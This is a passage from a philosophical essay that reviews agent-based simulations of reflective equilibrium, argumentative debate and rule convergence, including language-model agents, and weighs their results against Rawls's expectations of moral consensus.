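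It isn't clear how often this happens. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that connected reasoners are more likely to converge, "possibly irrespective" of whether they converge on the correct rule. One could measure how much accident affects the outcome by starting the same seven reasoners many times, with the same rules and intuitions, and counting how many different rules the group agrees on. The share of runs in which the group finds the planted rule doesn't measure this, because it treats all the wrong rules alike.

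### Is the agreement evidence?

If seven people reach the same rule independently, coincidence is a poor explanation, because seven random choices among 32 rules would all match only about once in a billion tries. But in a connected group, one early verdict may have influenced several later ones. If so, the number of people who agree overstates the support for their rule.

Economists study a related problem in models of social learning, where agents receive private signals and also watch what others do. In one example in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), four agents stand in a chain and each sees only her neighbors. The second agent sees that the third hasn't changed her action and infers what signal the fourth received. G, by contrast, gives H's verdict on a case the same weight whether H had an intuition about it or merely applied her rule. An agent who made that distinction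 could discount verdicts that rest on no evidence, and would have more reason to trust the resulting agreement.

Still, the experiments give some reason to trust even the agreement of reasoners like G. When intuitions were incomplete, the largest group in a connected network held the correct rule more often than the largest group among isolated reasoners. Hearing each other's verdicts could not have helped if those verdicts had carried no information. An outsider who knew that the reasoners' intuitions were sound but incomplete would therefore do better to follow the largest group in the complete network than the largest group in the empty one.

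But the outsider would have to know that the intuitions were sound. The model treats all 32 centers alike, so if Baumgaertner and Lassiter had planted intuitions around 00000 instead, the reasoners would have found that rule just as often. "Truth" in these experiments means the rule that fits everyone's planted intuitions. Precedent can help a group discover what its members' intuitions jointly support, but not whether those intuitions are right, so it would help a group whose members shared a consistent set of prejudices just as much.

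Unanimity can also add little when the reasoners haven't influenced one another. In the most successful condition, all seven reasoners have the same 32 intuitions, and each would find the correct rule alone. The agreement of the other six confirms that the first made no mistake, but it adds no evidence for the intuitions. Agreement is more informative when people start with different evidence, which is also when these reasoners have most to gain from listening to one another.

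Baumgaertner and Lassiter propose several ways to make precedent stronger. A reasoner could acquire an intuition from a neighbor's verdict, adopt the verdict outright, or defer to one or two group members designated as experts. Their early work suggests that these small changes have significant effects. They also expect larger groups with less regular networks to agree less often. Stronger precedent might well produce more agreement, but it would also make later verdicts depend more on earlier ones, so each additional person's agreement would be weaker evidence. A reasoner who could ask her neighbor for an argument and weigh it against her own commitments would be better able to tell a well-founded verdict from an accidental one.

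## Reasoners who argue with each other: simulated debates

When reasoner G hears a neighbor's verdict on a case, she can't ask what it is based on. In simulations of debate, agents can give reasons. One agent states an argument, and every agent whose position conflicts with it has to change something. These programs model debate rather than reflective equilibrium. Their agents have a position on each sentence but no theory, and they get no credit for simplicity. The programs can still test whether exchanging arguments reduces disagreement, a question the equilibrium models leave out.

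### Rules of debate

Gregor Betz, one of the three philosophers behind the 2021 equilibrium model, had earlier simulated debates on dialectical structures. In *Debate Dynamics* (2013), he asked whether controversial argument leads people to consensus and to the truth. These debates begin with no arguments and accumulate them, whereas the equilibrium model fixes all arguments in advance. Kopecky used Betz's framework to study polarization in *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents* (2022), and the rules below come from his version.

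Each agent accepts or rejects every sentence in the pool. In each round, the program picks a speaker and a listener at random, and the speaker states an argument with two or three premises. All the agents hear the argument and treat it as valid, so none of them may accept its premises and reject its conclusion. An agent that does must move to a position consistent with all the arguments so far, changing its verdict on as few sentences as possible. If several positions require equally few changes, the program picks one at random.

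An agent stays as close as possible to her current position, not the one she started with, so over many rounds she can drift far from her original judgments. Nothing limits this drift the way faithfulness does in the Beisbart-Betz-Brun model.

Speakers follow one of four strategies, which Kopecky adopted from Betz. When everyone takes a side on every sentence, the strategies differ in only two respects:

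| | Premises that the speaker accepts | Premises that the listener accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Any conclusion that the speaker accepts | Fortify | Convert |
| A conclusion that the speaker accepts and the listener rejects | Attack | Undercut |

Kopecky calls the strategies on the left egocentric, because the speaker argues from her own premises, and those on the right allocentric, because she argues from the listener's. Under a fifth strategy, "any", the speaker picks one of the four at random each time.

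Progress in a debate is measured by its density, which indicates how many positions the arguments have ruled out. If there are n sentences and Γ is the number of positions still consistent with all the arguments, then

D = (n − log₂ Γ) / n

With 20 sentences, there are 1,048,576 positions at the start, when the density D is 0. At a density of 0.4 there are 4,096 left, and at 0.8 there are 16. At a density of 1 only one position remains, so all the agents must hold it.

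### When debate produces consensus

Consensus is therefore certain if a debate reaches full density. In Betz's simplest simulations, which use random arguments, agreement before that point depends heavily on how the remaining positions are arranged, as well as on the two factors he expected to matter, which were how much the agents agreed at the start and how dense the debate had become. The remaining positions form separate groups in debates he calls fragmented and stay connected in those he calls compact.

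He followed 78 pairs of agents in fragmented debates and 76 in compact ones. Each pair agreed on more than 80% of the sentences at a density of 0.4. In both groups, further argument at first reduced average agreement. In the fragmented debates, agreement began to rise at a density of about 0.6 and was well above 95% by 0.8, because two agents on the same island have to move closer together as it shrinks. In the compact debates, agreement recovered slowly and didn't catch up until a density of at least 0.9.

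Agents who started in complete agreement could also come to disagree. About 2.5% of the starting positions coincided, and the first few arguments ended these accidental agreements because agents with the same position repaired it independently. *An Introduction to the Theory of Dialectical Structures* (Betz 2013) explains that this share is higher than chance would give because the sampling method makes extreme distances between starting positions, including zero, relatively common.

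People may not need to agree about everything. In *The Consensual Dynamics of Debates with Core Argumentation* (2013), Betz defines a separate density for a chosen core of sentences. If four of 20 sentences form the core, there are 16 possible positions on it. Once the arguments have ruled out all but one, everyone has to agree on the four core sentences, even if they still disagree about the others.

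### How one argument unites and another divides

An example with three sentences is enough to show both effects. Agent J accepts p1, p2 and p3. Agent K accepts p1 and p2 but rejects p3. When J argues, "p1 and p2, therefore p3", K has to accept p3, reject p1 or reject p2. Each option changes K's position on only one sentence, so the program picks one at random. Suppose K accepts p3. K and J then agree on all three sentences.

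Now a third agent argues, "p1 and p3, therefore not p2". J and K both accept all three sentences, so both have to revise. They can no longer reject p3 alone, because that would violate J's argument. Each can reject either p1 or p2, and they choose independently.

| Stage | J | K | Sentences in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Accepts p1, p2, p3 | Accepts p1, p2; rejects p3 | 1 |
| After the first argument | Accepts p1, p2, p3 | Accepts p1, p2, p3 | 0 |
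| After the second argument | Rejects p1; accepts p2, p3 | Rejects p2; accepts p1, p3 | 2 |

J and K were equally likely to make the same choice and stay in full agreement or to choose differently and end up two sentences apart, as in the last row. If K had responded to the first argument by rejecting p1 or p2 instead of accepting p3, she and J would have gone from one disagreement to two. Although J's argument was valid and K accepted both of its premises, it was twice as likely to increase their disagreement as to end it.

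As long as earlier arguments don't limit the choice of repairs, the chance that a revision brings the listener closer to the speaker equals the share of the argument's sentences on which the two disagree. K disagreed with J on one of three sentences, so the chance was one third.

This suggests why the strategies might have different effects. If the speaker argues from premises she accepts, the listener has to revise only when the listener accepts those premises too but rejects the conclusion. The listener then moves closer to the speaker only by accepting the conclusion, and the chance of this is one third with two premises and one quarter with three. If the speaker instead argues from premises the listener accepts, she may reject some of them herself, and the listener can also move closer by giving up one of those. When the two agents' positions are random, they disagree about each premise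 half the time, so the chance of moving closer averages two thirds with two premises and five eighths with three.

Some arguments have no effect. Kopecky gives the example of an agent who accepts p1 and p2, rejects p3, and argues, "p1 and p2, therefore not p3". Her opponent holds the opposite view on all three sentences, so he accepts neither premise and can go on accepting p3.

### How much polarization arguments produced

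In Kopecky's main experiment, 50 agents with random starting positions debated 20 sentences. He ran 1,000 debates for each of the four strategies and for the mixture, and measured the outcome when density reached about 0.8. Reaching that density took between 91 and 131 arguments on average, depending on the strategy.

His most informative measure is group divergence. An algorithm first sorts the agents into groups with similar positions. The distance between two agents is the share of sentences on which they disagree. For each agent, the program calculates the difference between her average distance to her own group and her average distance to everyone else. Group divergence is the average of these differences.

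| Strategy | Mean divergence, 50 agents and 20 sentences | Mean divergence, 20 agents and 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Fortify | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Any | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Undercut | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Convert | 0.29 | 0.30 |

A value of 0.41 means that an agent disagrees with outsiders on roughly eight more of the 20 sentences than with members of her own group. For convert, the difference is about six sentences. Individual debates varied a good deal. Divergence reached at least 0.4 by the end of 43% of the attack runs and 19% of the convert runs. Only 0.8% of the attack runs, but 16% of the convert runs, ended below 0.2, which Kopecky describes as hardly any increase from the start.

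Members of the same group also came to agree more under every strategy. Kopecky calls this combination of growing agreement within groups and growing distance between them "issue polarization". He distinguishes it from hostility between people, which his agents don't have.

A population can polarize in this sense even as overall disagreement declines. Suppose four agents all disagree with one another on half the sentences. Debate then leaves them in two pairs, with full agreement within each pair and the same disagreement as before between the pairs. Average agreement across all six pairings rises from 50% to 67%, while group divergence rises from 0 to 0.5. Freivogel's similarity scores therefore show whether reasoners end closer together than they began, whereas Kopecky's divergence scores don't.

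The smaller pool of ten sentences also leaves at most four positions at a density of 0.8, compared with 16 in the main experiment. With so few positions available, agents will tend to form tight groups, and the distance between the groups depends heavily on which positions happen to remain.

### Two camps that cannot persuade each other

Kopecky also started debates with two camps of 25 agents who disagreed about all 20 sentences. When speakers used attack or fortify, the camps stayed exactly as far apart as they started. When they used convert or undercut, divergence fell quickly to a moderate level.

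The first of these results follows from the rules alone. An egocentric speaker argues from her camp's premises to a conclusion her camp accepts. Her allies already comply with the argument, and it doesn't bind her opponents because they reject every premise, so no agent ever has to change her mind. Since both camps' positions survive every argument, at least two positions always remain and the density can't exceed 0.95. The debate therefore never reaches the consensus that comes at a density of 1, however long it runs.

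A speaker using convert or undercut argues from her opponents' premises to a conclusion they reject, so all 25 opponents have to revise their positions. Because the camps start out disagreeing about everything, any revision available after the first such argument brings an opponent one sentence closer to the speaker's camp. But the 25 opponents choose their revisions independently, so they also split among three or four new positions.

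In later experiments, reported in *Argumentation-induced rational issue polarisation*, Kopecky (2023) let 12 agents withhold judgment on some sentences. He started some debates with three opposed camps and found much the same difference between the strategies. Adding sentences to the pool during the debate helped opponents agree, because agents judged the new sentences without regard to camp. When the pool was complete from the start, agents who only fortified stayed in almost perfectly separate camps for a long time.

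Agents who began with 80% agreement also polarized, and under the fortify strategy their divergence was among the highest in the study. These agents share most of their premises, so egocentric arguments constrain many of them. They can respond by giving up a shared premise as easily as by accepting a disputed conclusion.

### Does this make polarization rational?

Kopecky designed the later study to answer an objection to an earlier model by Singer and colleagues. In that model, rational agents polarized because they could remember only seven of 500 reasons, and the polarization disappeared when they had perfect memory. Kopecky's agents remember every argument, hear everyone and respond to opponents as readily as to allies. He concludes that growing polarization isn't reliable evidence that anyone has reasoned badly.

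The simulations support this as a claim about what is possible, given his standards of rationality. Agents have to be consistent, follow arguments to their conclusions and change their positions as little as possible. But they don't weigh one argument against another, and they settle ties at random. When K can avoid inconsistency either by accepting p3 or by rejecting p1, a thoughtful person would ask which of the two sentences has better support. If J and K had access to the same evidence and weighed it in the same way, they might often choose the same repair and so diverge less.

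A speaker can also declare almost any inference valid, as long as at least one position remains consistent with all the arguments, and every agent must then accept that inference. Kopecky mentions a juror who grants that the defendant owned a certain knife but denies that this supports his guilt, because such knives are widely available. An agent in the model can't make this kind of objection. A programmer could represent it by adding the premise "such knives are rare", which jurors could then reject, but each added premise also gives listeners another way to avoid the conclusion.

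For the same reason, the consensus at full density has little value as evidence. If the agents had introduced other arguments, a different position might have survived and become the consensus. Kopecky doubts that debates above a density of 0.8 correspond to anything observable in the real world.

In the summary of his dissertation, *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*, Kopecky (2025) gives the main finding as a simple rule that populations polarize if agents argue egocentrically and depolarize if they argue allocentrically. The first claim doesn't apply to camps that are already fully polarized, because they can't move further apart. The second holds for populations that start out polarized, but when populations started from random positions, divergence rose under the allocentric strategies too, though less than under the egocentric ones.

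The dissertation also examines majority votes on each sentence among agents who still disagree. The outcome can be inconsistent even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three people all start from K's position, accepting p1 and p2 and rejecting p3. After J's argument, one accepts p3, one rejects p1 and one rejects p2. All three positions are now consistent, but two people still accept p1, two accept p2 and two reject p3, so the majority view is the position that J's argument ruled out. In Kopecky's simulations, such failures were strongly associated with the diversity of opinions in a group, but not with polarization.

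### Sharing rules without sharing views of justice

Gaus (2018), in *Self-organizing moral systems*, studies how people who disagree about justice might still come to share rules. Each agent has her own view of justice, including how important it is to act on rules that others also accept. Agents respond to each other's choices, with no central plan or social contract to coordinate them. Gaus finds that more diversity can sometimes make agreement more likely.

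A toy example, simpler than his models, shows how this can happen. Six people think rule X is more just and follow it, and four think the same of rule Y. Each would switch if enough people followed the other rule. If everyone requires at least seven, nobody switches. But if the four supporters of Y instead require six, seven, eight and nine, the first joins the six who follow X, which makes seven, so the second joins, and soon all ten follow X. The four require slightly more people on average than before (7.5 instead of 7), but because their thresholds vary, each switch triggers the next.

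All ten now act on the same rule, but the four who switched still think Y is more just. A measure of similarity between their judgments would show no change. This counts as convergence if people wanted a shared rule from it, but not if they wanted a reason to think that X is the better one.

Vallier (2017), in *Three Concepts of Political Stability*, uses an agent-based model to study what would keep such an arrangement going. He works within public reason liberalism, a family of views that require political institutions to be justified to the people who live under them. He calls a society durable if trust and cooperation are high, balanced if they vary little in the short run, and immune if it withstands people who break the rules. None of these definitions refers to how similar the citizens' moral views are, so the model concerns compliance, not convergence of judgments. Vallier does require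 people to comply for moral reasons rather than out of fear or self-interest.

### Agents built on language models

The sentences in Kopecky's debates have no content, so his agents can't find one premise more plausible than another. Agents built on large language models can discuss real questions in ordinary language. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *SCIOMIND* that agents in existing simulations of this kind usually converge too quickly on neutral or consensual positions when the topic is controversial, whereas people go on disagreeing.

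Yang and colleagues treat quick consensus as a defect because they want realistic simulations. *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics*, an earlier paper by Betz, distinguishes models meant to describe actual deliberation from models of ideal deliberation. A philosopher interested in ideal deliberation can't dismiss quick agreement just because people rarely achieve it, and has to find out what caused it.

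The agents may come to agree for reasons unrelated to their arguments. If they all run on the same language model, they share any opinions it acquired in training. An agent instructed to play a libertarian or a utilitarian starts from that position, but each time it reconsiders, it may drift back towards what the model would have said without the instruction. Two agents that do this will end up agreeing even if neither has learned anything from the other. Their agreement resembles that of the seven reasoners who all had the same 32 intuitions and would each have found the same rule alone. Agents might also concede points because the model was trained to be agreeable.

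Yang and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Yazici and colleagues in which language-model agents converged roughly as network theory predicts, but with biases that depended on the topic. The agents may have inherited these biases from opinions already in the model.

The rule for updating beliefs can also create agreement. In SCIOMIND, a belief is a number b between −1 and 1, and the program computes the next one from this formula:

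new belief = (1 − ρ) · [(1 − λ) · b + λ · S] + ρ · m

S is the influence of the agent's neighbors, and λ is her susceptibility to it. The anchor m is drawn from her memory, and its strength, ρ, ranges from 0.05 to 0.5 depending on her personality. To compute S, the program multiplies each neighbor's belief by a trust weight and by a closeness factor, which is 1 for identical beliefs and falls to 0 when beliefs differ by 1 or more.

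Suppose two agents start at 0.8 and −0.8, with λ at 0.5 and no anchor. Their closeness factor is 0, so neither should influence the other. But S is then also 0, the neutral position on this scale, so the formula as printed moves them to 0.4 and −0.4, and after a second round to 0.16 and −0.16. They have nearly reached a compromise without either offering a reason. With an anchor at each agent's original belief and ρ at 0.5, they would move only to 0.6 and −0.6 in the first round.

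In case studies of a policy debate, Yang and colleagues found that anchoring made beliefs more persistent and that richer personal profiles made opinions more diverse. Although these results concern policy rather than morality, they show that designers can increase or reduce agreement by changing parts of the program unrelated to the quality of the arguments.

An experiment on moral convergence would therefore need controls. Some agents could reconsider their positions alone, for as many rounds as the others spend in debate. If they move as far towards one another as the debaters do, the debate explains little of the convergence. The experimenter could also ask the model the same questions without assigning it a role. If agents from every starting position end up at that default answer, they have probably returned to a view they shared all along. The experimenter could also repeat the debate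 with models from different developers, although models trained on much the same text may share many opinions.

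## Why the studies reach different verdicts

Freivogel concludes that reflection "boosts agreement", while Baumgaertner and Lassiter, writing in the same year, found agreement "surprisingly difficult" to reach. Both conclusions fairly describe what the programs did, but the programs differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the headline results which difference matters. Changing one design choice within a single model is more informative.

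The table shows the main choices.

| | Freivogel | Baumgaertner and Lassiter, first model | Baumgaertner and Lassiter, precedent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Two random sets of commitments | Same rule or different rules, mostly random intuitions | Different rules, intuitions that all fit one rule |
| View at each step | Every theory, then every set of commitments | One case | One case |
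| Reward for systematic theories | Yes | No | No |
| Freedom to reopen verdicts | Yes | No | No |
| Contact between reasoners | None | None | Neighbors' verdicts |
| Measure of agreement | Same endpoint, compatibility, similarity | Number of different equilibria among ten reasoners | Whether the largest group holds the planted rule |
| Endpoints counted | Full equilibrium states only | All | All |

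### Starting points and yardsticks

In the runs that Baumgaertner and Lassiter examined most closely, all ten reasoners began with the same rule, so they could only stay in agreement or drift apart. Freivogel's pairs had plenty of room to move closer, since their mean similarity began at 0.46 and only 7% of them were compatible. The pairs in his study most like Baumgaertner and Lassiter's groups are the few that started out compatible, and 17% of those became incompatible. The same kind of reflection could therefore increase agreement among reasoners who start far apart and reduce it among those who start close together. But starting points can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because Baumgaertner and Lassiter's reasoners also failed to agree when they began with different rules.

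How the studies measure agreement matters at least as much. Suppose we counted Freivogel's reasoners the way Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted theirs. A typical subject in his second ensemble has 22 full equilibrium endpoints. If ten reasoners were equally likely to reach any of them, they would reach about eight different ones on average. The real number would be lower, since reasoners reach some endpoints much more often than others, but the group would probably still look badly divided.

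We can also apply Freivogel's similarity score to Baumgaertner and Lassiter's rules. Two rules with a tolerance of 0.2 and random centers give the same verdict on about 22 of the 32 cases on average, for a similarity of 0.70. This is higher than the 0.57 Freivogel's reasoners reached after reflection, but only because two narrow rules both reject most cases. So similarity scores from different models aren't comparable. We should instead compare how far the score rises or falls during reflection, but Baumgaertner and Lassiter did not measure the similarity of verdicts.

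The studies also differ in which reasoners they count. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count everyone, including a reasoner who has lowered her tolerance until she accepts nothing. Freivogel's agreement rate of 26.5% excludes reasoners who stop short of full equilibrium or could reach more than one such state. Across all pairs, the rate is 5%.

### Searching everything or one step at a time

Freivogel and Cacean tested a narrower search in the Beisbart-Betz-Brun model. In their local versions, a reasoner revising her commitments or theory can change her attitude to only one sentence per step. They ran both the original and local searches with the original formulas, which square the mismatches, and with linear ones, which don't. All four versions ran on the same 144,000 combinations of subject, initial commitments and weights, with six to nine sentences per subject and 36 weight settings. When options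 tied, the program followed every branch.

| Version | Branches per start | Different endpoints per start | Branches that end in a global optimum | Branches that end in full equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search, squared (the original) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 75% | 9% |
| Full search, linear | 2.2 | 2.2 | 73% | 23% |
| Local search, squared | 13.8 | 4.1 | 35% | 8% |
| Local search, linear | 9.0 | 1.6 | 54% | 48% |

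The figures for global optima come from *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, a chapter of the technical report, and the averages per start are calculated from the published totals. Full equilibrium is rarer here than in Freivogel's study partly because faithfulness has at least as much weight as account in 20 of the 36 settings.

With the original formulas, limiting reasoners to a local search cuts the share of branches that end in a global optimum from 75% to 35%. They can still reverse earlier changes, so the loss comes from the search alone. In *Summary*, the closing chapter, Freivogel and Cacean suggest, as one cause, that someone who changes one sentence at a time can miss a revision that depends on an argument with two premises. But with linear formulas, and with systematicity weighted above account, reasoners limited to a local search reached global optima about as often as the others.

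The table also bears on McPherson's inference that endpoints will be widely scattered because there is a vast number of possible orders of reflection. A local reasoner with linear formulas has nine branches on average but only 1.6 endpoints, so on these small subjects most of her branches lead to the same endpoint.

Freivogel and Cacean did not measure agreement between reasoners, but they found that a narrow search increased the number of endpoints reached from each starting point with one kind of formula and reduced it with the other. A narrow search is therefore unlikely to explain Baumgaertner and Lassiter's result by itself. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also don't let their reasoners reopen a verdict, which prevents them from cycling through the same positions. Freivogel's model doesn't need this rule, because every change has to raise the reasoner's score.

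The score ensures that the process stops even when reasoners can reopen verdicts, and it gives them all the same standard for choosing a theory. A programmer who removes the score needs another way to stop the process, and locking verdicts is an obvious one. The published studies therefore can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the lock and how much from the missing standard. A programmer could separate the two effects by keeping the score but locking each sentence once a local reasoner has taken a side on it.

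### What changes with the weights

Freivogel repeated his comparisons under four other weight settings, which provide the best evidence about the effect of a reward for systematic theories:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Same endpoint | Compatible, start → end | Mean similarity, start → end | Endpoints per subject (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 13% → 23% | 0.54 → 0.55 | 55 |
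| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 13% → 30% | 0.56 → 0.57 | 33 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 5% → 31% | 0.53 → 0.59 | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 7% → 31% | 0.46 → 0.57 | 22 |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 18% → 57% | 0.59 → 0.67 | 16 |

When systematicity has a high weight and faithfulness a low one, reasoners share an endpoint more than twice as often as when the reverse is true, and their endpoints are compatible more than twice as often. Freivogel attributes this to systematicity. In the three settings where faithfulness has a weight of 0.10, raising systematicity from 0.20 to 0.35 to 0.55 reduces the number of endpoints from 32 to 22 to 16. But the share of pairs with the same endpoint goes from 31% to 27% to 34%, and the share with compatible endpoints changes only at the last step. So giving systematicity more weight reduces the number of endpoints each time, but it clearly increases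 agreement only in the one setting where systematicity outweighs account.

Freivogel's finding that reflection makes positions more similar also depends on reasoners giving little weight to faithfulness, meaning how well they keep their initial commitments. In the two settings where that weight is 0.25 or more, mean similarity rises by only 0.01, about a seventh of a point on a scale where a single contradiction counts for two points. Compatibility increases under all five settings.

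The starting values in the table also vary, although weights can't affect what anyone believes before reflecting. Freivogel counts only pairs that reach full equilibrium, and presumably different pairs do so under different weights. In the setting where 57% of pairs end up compatible, for example, 18% were compatible at the start. That setting still shows the largest gain, 39 percentage points compared with 10 in the setting with the lowest systematicity.

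All five settings give account more weight than faithfulness. In his dissertation, Freivogel also chose two contrasting settings with a weight of only 0.10 for account, but the article doesn't report results for them.

### A shared taste for simple theories

If reasoning well includes preferring systematic theories, then agreement that results from this preference is a success of reflection, just as agreement that results from respect for logic would be. Defenders of reflective equilibrium can say that they always asked for systematic principles. But a reasoner has to decide how much weight to give simplicity, and respecting logic involves no such decision. In each of Freivogel's comparisons, both reasoners give simplicity the same weight and accept the same background arguments.

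Suppose reasoner A of the trolley example has a twin who starts with the same three judgments and accepts the same arguments, but whose weights are 0.46 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.44 for faithfulness. A adopted the single principle s4, that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing one, and gave up her judgment about the switch. Her twin compares the same theories:

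| Theory | Z for A | Z for her twin |
|---|---|---|
| {s4} | 0.9419 | 0.9514 |
| {s1, s2, s3} | 0.9094 | 0.9724 |

The twin adopts her three judgments as her theory, rejects s4 because it conflicts with her judgment about the switch, and makes no further changes. Both women are now in full equilibrium. They began in complete agreement but now contradict each other about the switch and the principle, only because A cares more about simplicity.

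Freivogel's dissertation describes a similar case, using the seven-sentence structure from the 2021 paper. A reasoner who starts with sentences 1, 3, 4 and 7 can reach either of two full equilibrium states, depending on the weights. Her theory has one principle when systematicity dominates and two when account and faithfulness dominate, and in the second case she keeps more of her initial commitments.

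Freivogel also offers a proof that every Pareto-efficient position is best under some choice of weights. (A position is Pareto-efficient if no other is at least as good on all three criteria and better on at least one.) The proof fails for some compromises. If three positions score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two criteria, the third is Pareto-efficient but is not the best under any weights. Even so, reasoners with different weights can have different best positions, and a comparison that gives everyone the same weights leaves out this source of disagreement.

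With a faithfulness weight of 0, taste alone determines which positions are best. Freivogel and Cacean excluded this weight because the global optima are then simply all the one-principle theories with their consequences, as they explain in the *Introduction*. Everyone would have the same list of best positions, whatever she believed at first. The setting with the highest systematicity comes fairly close to this. It leaves 16 endpoints per subject, and up to 14 of these are the one-principle positions that exist whatever the arguments are.

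Reasoners are also more likely to be compatible when they hold fewer opinions. Suppose two reasoners choose at random from seven sentences and their negations, with no arguments linking the sentences. If each accepts just one, they will be compatible 13 times out of 14, but if each takes a side on all seven, the chance falls to 1 in 128. In *Trivial Endpoints*, Freivogel and Cacean report that a reasoner very rarely ends up with a single commitment as her whole theory under the original formulas, but does so in 32% of branches with local search and linear formulas. That version also has by far the highest rate of full equilibrium, so some of its apparent success may come from reasoners who have given up almost all their opinions.

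Agreement that comes from systematicity would be more impressive if the preferred theories explained more than their rivals. The model's formula doesn't guarantee this, as reasoner B's one-verdict theory showed, so the extra agreement in Freivogel's simulations looks more like the effect of a shared preference for systematic theories than a success of reflection. A simple test would be to give the two reasoners in each pair different weights and see how much of the agreement remains.

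### One endpoint or one best answer?

Freivogel found that 77% of the starts that led to full equilibrium had only one such endpoint. Even so, several positions often tie for the best score. *General Ensemble Properties*, another chapter of the technical report, reports more than one global optimum for 62% of starts with the original formulas and 54% with the linear ones. These figures don't contradict Freivogel's, because they cover all 36 weight settings and include optima that aren't full equilibrium states.

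The simulated reasoner overlooks many of these ties because she never finds all the optima. Runs of the original version reach 49% of the optima, averaged over all weights. They reach only 17% to 34% when faithfulness has a weight of 0.10 and account at least 0.2, and three of Freivogel's five settings fall in that range. Starts with very many optima strongly affect these percentages. A reasoner may therefore have a single endpoint only because her search is limited, and a more thorough search might find other endpoints that are equally good.

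The shape of the formulas also matters. With linear formulas, each additional mismatch lowers the score by the same amount. Bringing one commitment into line with the theory improves account by at least as much as it can reduce faithfulness, and if the commitment was merely missing, faithfulness isn't reduced at all. As Freivogel and Cacean prove in *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, every global optimum is therefore a full equilibrium state if account outweighs faithfulness. If faithfulness outweighs account, the commitments in every global optimum are as faithful as possible to the initial ones. Squared formulas make the shift between these two outcomes gradual, because the effect of one more mismatch depends on how many there already are.

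With the squared formulas, Reasoner B, who started with {s2, ¬s3}, gave up one of her two judgments at random. With linear formulas and the same weights, she adopts both as principles, accepts ¬s4 and stops with a Z of 0.883. Giving up either judgment would still raise Z to 0.975, but she no longer faces that tie because she can't reach either option without changing her theory and her commitments at the same time. Reasoner A finishes as before, and the final similarity between the two women falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

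### How much agreement would chance produce?

Before reflection, about one in 2,088 random pairs of sets with at least three commitments each is identical. Agreement of 26.5% is high by comparison. A stricter baseline is 4.5%, the rate at which two reasoners would match if each picked one of 22 endpoints at random.

The endpoints aren't equally popular, though. Two random starts would lead to the same endpoint at least 7% of the time, going by the popularity figures for the one structure Freivogel shows in detail. If each endpoint in the most popular quarter attracts between 58 and 200 starts, the rate is about 9%. If one endpoint attracts more than half of all starts, the rate could be as high as a third. Anyone could calculate the exact rate from the raw data Freivogel has published.

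An endpoint is popular because reflection leads many different starts to it, so at least some of these matches are a form of convergence. The baseline of 7% or more estimates how often reflection leads two reasoners with unrelated starting points to the same endpoint. Any agreement beyond that probably comes from overlap between initial commitments. Freivogel's pairs include more near-identical starts than independent draws would, and pairs that start close together are the most likely to reach the same endpoint. His 26.5% may therefore overstate how often two unrelated reasoners would agree, and he doesn't report the rate separately for pairs that began far apart.

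If all endpoints were equally popular, the chance of a match would be 1.8% with 55 endpoints and 6.3% with 16. The observed rates are 15% and 34%, about eight and five times as high. The high-systematicity weights, which leave only 16 endpoints, therefore produce the most agreement, but that agreement exceeds the baseline by the smallest factor.

### Small subjects, random content and no data on people

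Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of a single article on the trolley problem uses 25 sentences. With that many, the original model would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at each commitment step. With nine sentences, the most that Freivogel and Cacean tried, it has to compare 19,683. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's subjects have 32 cases, but only one rule at a time to account for them.

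As the pool grows from six to nine sentences, full equilibrium becomes less common, and local reasoners, the only ones who could handle a realistic subject, find global optima less often. The average number of global optima doesn't grow, which is some evidence against Freivogel's expectation that larger subjects will produce more ties. But the range of sizes is very narrow, and Freivogel and Cacean say their results provide no solid basis for conclusions about larger pools.

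Most of the content is random as well. About 45% of the starting positions in the technical report contradict the arguments of their subject, whereas Rawls wanted people to start from considered judgments. The arguments may also be unusually weak or strong compared with those in real disputes. Freivogel and Cacean required a density between 0.15 and 0.5, which for seven sentences leaves roughly 11 to 62 of the 128 complete positions consistent. They did not test how density affects the results, partly because 50 subjects per pool size seemed too few. Betz's simulated debates suggest that density could matter a good deal.

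Finally, none of these studies bases its settings on observations of people. Beisbart and colleagues chose the penalty of 0.3 for a missing commitment, Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose dispositions between 90% and 100%, and Freivogel chose weights that help his reasoners succeed. An experimenter could estimate some of these values by giving people A's problem. Once they had accepted the principle and seen that it conflicts with their judgment about the switch, the experimenter could record whether they revised the judgment or kept it as an exception. If most kept it, that would suggest they give faithfulness more weight than account, whereas all five of Freivogel's settings give account more weight.

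## Rawls's hope for consensus, weighed against the results

How much the simulations count against Rawls depends on what he expected reflection to achieve. *A Theory of Justice* leaves open whether everyone who reflects well would reach the same moral theory, and by 1993 Rawls expected free citizens to keep disagreeing about morality.

### What Rawls expected, and when

In 1971, Rawls asked whether there is a unique equilibrium but set the question aside. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he granted that even one person might have several equilibria, and that the principles she settles on might depend on her initial judgments or the course of her reflection.

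Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, compares two passages of *A Theory of Justice* that differ on what an equilibrium describes. In section 4, a theorist looks for a fair description of the original position and reaches equilibrium when the principles it yields match her considered judgments. In section 9, a person weighs rival accounts of her own sense of justice and either revises her judgments to fit one of them or keeps her original judgments. On the second account, two people who reach different equilibria may have different senses of justice without either having misused the method.

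The book's larger argument assumes more agreement than that. Rawls wanted the contract to start from conditions that people generally share, and he designed his principles for a well-ordered society, whose members publicly accept the same conception of justice. But he did not claim that reflection would produce this agreement.

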